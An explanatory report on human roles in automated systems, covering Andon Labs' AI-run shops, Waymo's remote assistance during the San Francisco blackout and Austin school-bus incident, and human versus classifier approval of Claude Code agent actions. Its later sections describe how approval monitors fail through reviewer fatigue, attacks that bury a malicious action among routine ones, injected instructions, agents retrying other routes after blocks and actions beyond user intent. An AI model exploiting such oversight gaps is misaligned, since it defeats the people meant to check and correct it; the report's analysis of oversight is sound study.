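# Human-in-the-loop roles in AI-run infrastructure: what people do there, what they cost and how much they control

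## The roles people hold inside automated systems

Automated systems rarely run without people. A robotaxi company keeps staff at desks to answer questions from its cars, a power station keeps operators in a control room, and a software company that lets AI agents write its code may still ask an engineer to accept the changes. Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", but the jobs have little in common. Some people make decisions, while others only watch, sign or carry boxes. The term therefore gives almost no information about what the person can do. Assessing a role requires knowing what it achieves, how much money and time it takes, and how much more the system would produce without it.

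### A chain of four steps

Most automated processes repeat four steps: sensing, deciding, acting and checking. In a data centre, a building full of computer servers, thermometers measure the air temperature, a controller works out how fast the cooling fans should turn, the fans speed up, and a later reading shows whether the room has cooled. Then the cycle starts again, which is why engineers call it a loop.

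A person can step in at several points in an automated system. A technician can read a gauge that no sensor covers. An engineer can choose between settings that the controller proposes, or refuse them all. Someone can turn a valve that has no motor, and someone else can check whether the later reading makes sense. These four people differ greatly in power, though they may look alike on an organisation chart. The person at the valve may have no say in whether to turn it, and the person who checks the reading may be too late to prevent damage.

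### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot complete a step until a person acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop when the system runs and nobody can intervene. If the person falls asleep, a process with a human in the loop stops, while one with a human on the loop continues unwatched.

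The labels fit single steps better than whole systems. In an early demonstration, OpenAI's web agent, Operator, made dinner reservations and bought concert tickets but handed control to the user for login and payment details. The user was in the loop for paying and at most on the loop for the rest. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, which describes the demonstration, distinguishes three things that technology executives mean by the phrase: people who give an AI assistant its instructions, people to whom an agent hands over at key moments, and people who audit the finished work. Some tasks leave little time for a person to step in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a discussion quoted by Axios that he had never heard anyone object to AI intercepting incoming missiles, where the response has to be very quick.

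Whether a process waits for a person does not settle how much that person can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make this second property precise with a device from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They treat the automated process as a program and the person as an "oracle", an outside source that the program consults at certain points. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the program's path forks there and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The power to halt the program does not count. This gives three classes:

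- With no real query, the person can let the process run or stop it, and nothing else ("trivial monitoring").
- With exactly one, at the very end, the person's answer is the output ("endpoint action").
- With more than one, and no limit fixed in advance, person and program pass the work back and forth ("involved interaction").

Their example is a route planner in a car. If it offers one route to accept or refuse, the driver is monitoring. If it offers several, the driver's choice is an endpoint action. A driver who also decides when to leave, where to stop and what kind of road to take is involved. The same example shows a limit of the formalism. Twenty yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (more than a million) routes, but a driver can answer twenty questions and couldn't read the whole list.

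The two ways of sorting differ on a very common job, in which a person must approve or reject a proposed action. By the definition above, that person is in the loop, because nothing happens until he or she answers. Chiodo and colleagues would class the same job as trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop, because a yes or no cannot change what the machine proposes. Both descriptions are right, since the person has a veto but no other influence. Anyone who hears only "in the loop" will probably assume the person has more influence than that.

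Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, since every real query also reveals something of what the machine is doing at that moment. They derive this ranking from the structure of the computation, so it compares how much safety each arrangement makes possible. A tired reviewer may achieve much less.

### Five roles

An exception handler is a person whom the system calls only when it has low confidence or cannot continue, such as the remote employee who tells a stopped robotaxi whether it may pass a roadblock. An approver must accept or reject a proposed action before the system carries it out. For example, a programmer may have to confirm that an AI agent can delete a folder. A standby operator monitors a running process and takes over when automation fails, as a pilot does when the autopilot disconnects. A signatory is responsible for the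 result, like the doctor who signs a report that software drafted. A manual worker carries out physical steps that a machine assigns, like the warehouse picker who walks to whichever shelf the screen shows.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. An airline captain, for example, is a signatory throughout the flight and also a standby operator for most of it.

Each role rests on an assumption that can fail. The exception handler, for example, is useful only if the system detects when it cannot handle a situation. Most systems cannot detect their own limits well enough to hand over control reliably in unusual situations. The belief that they can is one of the common misconceptions examined in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions. This account relies on a summary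 by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025).

The signatory's weakness is that a signature looks the same whether it follows a careful check or no check at all. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's (2019) term "moral crumple zone" for the bad case. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A person can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and so protect a faulty system, which then stays in use.

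### The manual worker and Project Vend

Manual workers can be necessary to an automated system without being in charge of it. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in partnership with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The model, which staff nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. For anything physical it had to email Andon Labs, whose workers restocked and inspected the shop for an hourly fee. The shop would have had nothing to sell without them, but restocking gave them no say over prices, and the shop lost money partly because Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

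The people who filled the fridge in this case were also running the experiment. Andon Labs had helped to set up the test and, unknown to the model, also played the wholesaler. As experimenters, its staff were what Chiodo and colleagues call "human in command", because they determined how the system as a whole would work. The restocking job itself gave them no such control. Anthropic's report on the second phase, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes newer models and better tools, with people still delivering the goods and stacking the shelves. But Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the model would always check with a human before it bought anything, which gave a person the role of approving purchases.

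In a later experiment, the workers and the experimenters were different people. In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, inventory and pricing, while attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorised the employee to take cash or cards. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken, according to The Next Web's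 *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

Manual workers have some informal influence because they can see the room and know things the agent does not. Andon Labs also started a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. During the first week of inventory, Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove. Willison (2026) relays in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that when the staff objected, Mona proposed using the high-speed oven, and they corrected the plan by explaining that the eggs would probably explode. They had less success with the 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes that Mona bought for fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame" on a shelf in view of the customers.

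### Verification and automation bias

In the egg example, the café staff were doing verification, which means checking whether a machine's output or action is correct and acceptable. An action can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee asked Claudius for a contract that would fix the price of onions for the following January. A second AI agent, installed as Claudius's chief executive, worked out the terms: 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The multiplication was right, but another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind, and the agents dropped the plan.

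The supervising agent had already enthusiastically approved the idea. Anthropic observes that it shared many of the blind spots of Claudius, the shopkeeping agent, as one would expect when both run on the same model. A checker is most useful when it knows something the system doesn't, and here a colleague who knew an obscure point of law was more useful than the supervising agent.

People who check a machine's work are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept the machine's advice and to miss what it fails to flag. For example, a clerk reviewing loan applications that software has marked red or green might refuse an applicant because of a red mark, even though the file plainly contains a typing error, or pass a forged payslip because the mark was green. The second error is the bigger problem for an organisation that relies on him, since catching unflagged problems is a large part of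 the reason for having a clerk.

Chiodo and colleagues list automation bias, fatigue, overload and lack of courage among the failures of the human component. They expect such failures to be a particular risk where the person can only say "proceed" or "halt". A bored or timid person in that position has no effect on the outcome, yet the process still looks supervised from outside. Whether oversight works therefore depends largely on how the organisation arranges the job. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where a decision puts people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements where the risk is low.

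### Why organisations keep people, and what would count as success

Organisations put people in automated systems for at least five reasons. Whether someone doing the same work succeeds or fails depends on the reason, so different reasons need different measures of success.

The plainest reason to use a person is that the machine cannot do the step. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes a joke that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, made at a business conference: "There's no API for a coffee maker." He meant that no software interface lets an agent operate one. The person in this role succeeds if the coffee gets made, and the reason for using a person no longer applies once somebody builds a machine that can make it.

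A second reason to involve a person is that errors are costly. Adding a person then succeeds if it reduces expensive mistakes by enough to cover the person's cost. This can be measured, and the result may not favour the human. As Axios notes, keeping a human in the loop assumes that people make better decisions than AI, which isn't always true.

Some laws require a person to be involved in automated decisions, and European regulators have tried to stop organisations from meeting that requirement in name only. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that the Spanish data protection authority quotes in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a company cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies what the software produces and has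 no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as fully automated. Other rules require a person only afterwards. EU law on online platforms, for example, brings "appropriately qualified staff" into content moderation after software may already have made the first decision. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, raises the question of how such intervention lends legitimacy to an automated decision, and whether a person's presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The concept of "meaningful human control" responds to this problem by requiring that people's reasons shape what the system does and that someone can properly answer for it.

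A fourth reason to keep a person in the loop is that someone must be liable. The arrangement serves that purpose if an injured party can find a person or company that answers for the harm, though it may still be unfair. A summary of *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article, gives the example of a driver who is prompted to take over from an autonomous car moments before a crash. The driver can be blamed for an accident he has no way to prevent.

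The last reason to keep a person is to preserve jobs or people's influence over what happens. In this case, a slower or more expensive process is not a sign of failure, because the organisation accepted this when it kept the person.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles, including corrective, accountability, "warm body" and "friction" roles. A person in a friction role is there to slow the process down, so counting the cases they handle per hour would measure the opposite of what the role is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to stop carelessly placing a human in the loop and to regulate the human-in-the-loop system as a whole, which is hard to do before anyone has said what the human is there to accomplish.

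Several people at Andon Labs took part in a decision to dismiss an Andon Market employee, although Petersson describes his company's shops as having no human decision-makers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Luna, the shop's AI agent, had dismissed the employee, who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but failed to apply it. Staff at Andon Labs told the agent to search its records for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

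The arrangement made Andon Labs liable for the dismissal, because the company formally employs every worker. Human involvement helped catch an error when a prompt made Luna look up its policy, but the prompt came late. Petersson himself thought a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. It is harder to judge how well the review protected the employee. The company promises that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and it kept that promise in the literal sense. But the reviewers reached the decision Luna had recommended, and a single case cannot show whether they would have overruled a bad recommendation.

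## Remote staff who answer questions from robotaxis

Most exception handlers at robotaxi companies give remote assistance, which means they advise a vehicle from a distance while it keeps control of its own driving. This works only if their answers are correct and arrive soon enough. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had trouble with both in the winter of 2025–26.

### From question to answer

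Much of the public detail about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office later published their replies. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares its remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The specialists can tell a truck about an unusual road closure, but the truck's software works out whether and how to get past it.

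Waymo's reply has the fullest account of a single request. If a car comes to a lane blocked with cones, for example, its software sends images and a question, and an assignment system passes them to an available agent certified for that type of request. The agent answers the question or suggests a path around the cones. The software then checks the advice against what the car's sensors detect at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one case that Waymo filmed, a car held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange takes seconds on average. The agent then returns to a general pool and may next help a car in another city.

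Waymo says its software may send a request even when it could proceed with confidence, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The agent is therefore in the loop only when the car stays stopped until an answer arrives.

For the simplest requests, an agent checks whether a car's cabin is clean. The most complex cases go to a US-based group called the Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

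### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a network connection, but people often confuse the two. Sims originally wrote in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Waymo cars were "switching control" to remote drivers. The article was later corrected to say that the staff supply information while the car keeps driving itself.

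Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps their speed at 10 mph. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, though it has a similar tool for cars that have stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training. The other five companies told Markey that their remote staff do not drive the vehicles.

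The distinction between advising a car and steering it matters because every connection has some latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 30 mph a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a person steering it from the Philippines would always see the view from a few metres back. Someone who only answers a question can tolerate that delay, as long as the car's own software brakes for whatever appears in the meantime.

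### Waymo's staffing in numbers

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent on duty. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 agent-hours a week, or about one hour for every 34 rides. If everyone worked 40 hours a week, that would require nearly 300 people.

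By October the fleet had grown to around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles, according to the commentator Herger (2026) in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. That would be 57 to 64 vehicles per agent if staffing were the same as in February, but the number of agents may have changed too. Waymo also told Markey that better software had materially reduced requests per mile, and that it expected this to continue.

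### When many cars ask at once

A ratio such as 43 vehicles per agent describes the service fairly well as long as cars need help at unrelated times. A worked example shows what happens when their requests coincide. The request rates in it are assumptions because Waymo keeps the real ones secret, and the answer time of 30 seconds is also an assumption.

An agent who needs 30 seconds per answer can handle 120 requests an hour, so 70 agents can handle 8,400. On a quiet day, each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour. The agents are busy just over a third of the time, and hardly any car waits. Suppose something goes wrong in a city with 800 of the cars, and each of those starts sending 15 requests an hour while the other 2,200 still send one.

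| | Requests per hour |
|---|---|
| 800 cars in the affected city, 15 requests each | 12,000 |
| 2,200 cars elsewhere, 1 request each | 2,200 |
| Total arriving | 14,200 |
| Cleared by 70 agents | 8,400 |
| Added to the queue | 5,800 |

After ten minutes, about 970 requests are waiting. The agents need about seven minutes to clear that many, so a new request waits that long.

This simple version overstates the queue because it lets cars send new requests while they are still waiting for an answer. If each car instead waits for its answer before it drives on and can ask again, the queue levels off at about 430 requests, with a wait of about three minutes. That is still bad for the city, because about that many of its 800 cars would be standing still at any moment.

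The company has 43 vehicles per agent on both the quiet day and the day of the jam. Ordinary requests have separate causes, such as a double-parked van in one street and roadworks in another, so they arrive at different times over the hour. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem within minutes. Sharing one pool of agents among all cities smooths out small local peaks, but during a large peak, cars in unaffected cities also have to wait in the same queue unless the company sorts requests by urgency.

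A company could hire enough agents for the peak. In the simple version that takes at least 119, most of whom would have nothing to do on a quiet day. The company could also reduce the number of questions. If the 800 cars each sent seven an hour instead of 15, the original 70 agents would keep up.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote agent that the car may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests led to a backlog and slow answers.

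Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. The first signals failed around noon, and 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between then and 11 pm. Confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Over the eleven hours, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to go and move the car in the remaining cases.

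The Voice of San Francisco reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. So the hotline staff, who might have sorted out individual cars by telephone, were overloaded as well.

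Waymo at first kept the number of stops confidential. At a state conference in January, its representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counted at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which seems to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

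Before Waymo published its explanation, outsiders could only guess at the cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered whether the cars had lost their connection or were rejecting the advice they received. He also suggested that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order of answers mattered, and a system that treats every car separately would miss this. Waymo's account of a backlog fits that last explanation best. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in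 the cars.

The cars did what Waymo had designed them to do, but a car that stops at an intersection can be a serious problem for an ambulance behind it, even if its passengers may be safe. Several companies did not account for this when they assured Markey that a slow or missing answer is not dangerous because the vehicle can pull over or come to a controlled stop. Smith argues that the industry's own classification should reflect this problem. A level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without human help, so he thinks level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that simply pauses in a lane where a human driver would not.

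Waymo's main technical remedy was to reduce the number of questions. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its product director Chinmay Jain told the city (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). A new internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals spike. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment, when the extra questions were little burden. With hundreds of cars in one city, those questions helped to block the streets.

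This is probably the right fix for dark traffic lights, given how many the cars crossed that day. But Waymo has not published how often a confirmation prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't tell how much safety it gave up. An earthquake or a flood would raise different questions, which the blackout setting does not cover. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to have a much larger workforce available in emergencies. Waymo's representatives declined to say when capacity would increase.

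### A wrong answer in Austin

More staff would not have helped in Austin, Texas, where the agent replied while the car was still waiting but gave the wrong answer. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires traffic to stop in this situation, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended.

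Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a cause, so it isn't clear why the agent got it wrong. Waymo told Markey that it measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and that agents who make a mistake lose their certification until they have retrained. Measuring handling time may encourage agents to rush, though nothing published shows that it did here.

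The companies had all assured Markey that their software would not act on dangerous advice. Waymo was most specific about paths, saying its software is designed to refuse a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions. The car can check a path with its sensors, which can detect a cyclist or a wall in the way. The answer to a factual question is harder to check, since the software was already unsure when it asked. In Austin the road in front of the car may well have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found no reason to stop. The car's ability to reject advice therefore protects much better against collisions than against a mistaken answer about what something is or what the law requires.

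The human answer made things worse in this case, since the car had already stopped correctly. The software would not necessarily do better alone, though. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The NTSB is also investigating a later pass, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

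### What Markey criticised, and what the companies answered

About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, which especially angered Markey. He called it "completely unacceptable" at a Senate hearing in February. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the other six companies uses remote staff abroad, and that only Waymo has a substantial share of agents without a US driving licence. Waymo replied that its overseas agents hold Philippine licences, learn the local road rules and leave the most complex cases to the US team. It also argued that delay depends less on geographic distance than on the route through the network. Markey's office pointed to Waymo's own figures, which show a delay of 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the US.

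That difference matters little for remote assistance. A tenth of a second is important to someone who is steering, but much less so to someone who takes several seconds to answer a question, and on 20 December the queue added minutes. The licence is a more reasonable concern, because traffic rules differ between countries, but the only wrong answer in the inquiry came from an agent in Michigan. Markey's office cited the Austin case when it asked whether the agent had a US licence, but didn't mention the agent's location, which the NTSB had identified. No published figures compare the error rates of the two groups.

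Markey's complaint about secrecy is better supported. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. May Mobility replied that its figures change constantly and that companies do not measure them in a standard way, so comparisons could be misleading. Waymo called the data a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, and added that the raw number of requests is not very informative when the cars resolve most of them without help. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. That is encouraging, but these percentages do not show how many interactions there were in total.

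Waymo's objection to counting raw requests is fair, but it also withheld the proportion of sessions that led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. Markey had asked for that figure, which would have dealt with the objection. Waymo listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it can be calculated from the number of agents on duty and the fleet size, both given in the same letter. Estimating how long cars would wait in the next blackout requires the number of requests by city and time of day, which Waymo says it tracks to plan its staffing.

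## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Robotaxi companies keep secret how often their remote staff step in. Far more is public about the people who approve AI agents' actions on a computer, mainly because Anthropic has published data on users of Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The results need some caution because Anthropic was measuring its own product, but only Anthropic can see how all those users respond to approval requests.

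### What the approver sees

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model working in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through a tool and observes the outcome. An approval gate interrupts the loop before the agent acts. The software around the model holds the proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. In Claude Code, the proposal is often a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer to run a program, delete files or send data. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code prompted users for permission to run such commands, to edit files and to read files outside the folder where it started.

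The user sees the command and can allow it, refuse it or tell the program to stop asking. The command alone may not give the user enough information to decide. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command, `make clean && make`. It deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because its effect depends on a file whose contents don't appear in the command.

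Approval prompts have no deadline, so the time pressure comes from how many there are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number at dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts would take an hour and forty minutes a day. Anthropic doesn't report how long people actually take.

A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and some of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

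### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an alternative to asking the user. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and attributes this to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that follows many repeated requests. In auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, decides instead. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no decision. Shell commands and most other actions go through a fast check that leans towards blocking, and any action it flags gets a slower second check. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

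If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then acts as an exception handler. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

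The main evidence for the change is an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Auto mode then judged the same commands. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of cases in which the tester and auto mode disagreed, and the other cells in this table are calculated by subtraction.

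| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' detection rate was 13.6%, and the classifier's was 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

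The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would explain the fall, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so differences between quick and slow testers may account for part of it. Fatigue can't explain why even fresh testers let through about five out of six dangerous commands.

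### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little to lose, because the files weren't theirs. A developer guarding her company's customer database would probably do better. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. More importantly, the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so blocking every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier would have stopped.

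The March account partly fills this gap. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic also wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checks every action. The two accounts are compatible if few people check that carefully. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

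Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve by hand. Another limitation is that an AI model did the grading. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It says that business customers who adopt auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

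Outside firms also tested the classifier in cooperation with Anthropic, but they did not test human approvers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking it with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs hid instructions in material that the agents read. None of its attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded even with approval prompts switched off and no classifier, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks.

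The closest thing to an independent test of human approvers is a browser game in which players allow or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions by self-selected players. They caught about two-thirds of the threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. In ordinary work, an approver may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one, and may not be expecting it.

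The players also blocked safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which just deletes the results of an earlier build, 45% of the time. Only about one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that tried to access things like stored passwords and keys. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. They approved it 65% of the time, even though the log just above the prompt showed the script, including the part that sent data to an outside server. So showing approvers what a command will do isn't enough if they're in a hurry.

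### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users' approval rate for prompts had reached 97% by August. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, which may be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a reviewer rejects 30 prompts in every 1,000 and catches the same share of dangerous ones as the testers, 13.6%. In about 7,400 prompts, she would stop one dangerous command, let about six others through and reject about 220 prompts in total. Most of the prompts she rejects would therefore not be dangerous, though rejecting them may still be useful, for instance when the agent is about to install the wrong program.

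A perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9% of these prompts. Another reviewer could reject the same 30 in 1,000 and catch every dangerous command or none of them. The detection rate matters most, but it is hard to measure in ordinary use, where 10,000 prompts would contain only about ten dangerous commands, so Anthropic had to plant one.

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. People evidently read the plans and have opinions about them. But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another design, and the rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans they accept.

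### When asking more often catches less

If scrutiny falls with every request, a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low scores through and sends the rest to a person. The person's reliability after *ℓ* reviews is

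r(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every danger up to that point, 60% by the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard doesn't send it for review or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold makes the first failure rarer but the second more common. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of dangerous actions through, while sending every action let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of actions and let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

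An attacker could hide a malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success.

No human reviewers took part in the study. Turan chose the 125 actions, mostly hard cases, and labelled them alone. About two-thirds needed approval or a block. An AI model scored the unclear ones. In a separate test, three AI personas stood in for human reviewers and agreed only moderately on what was risky. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the main result follows from that assumption.

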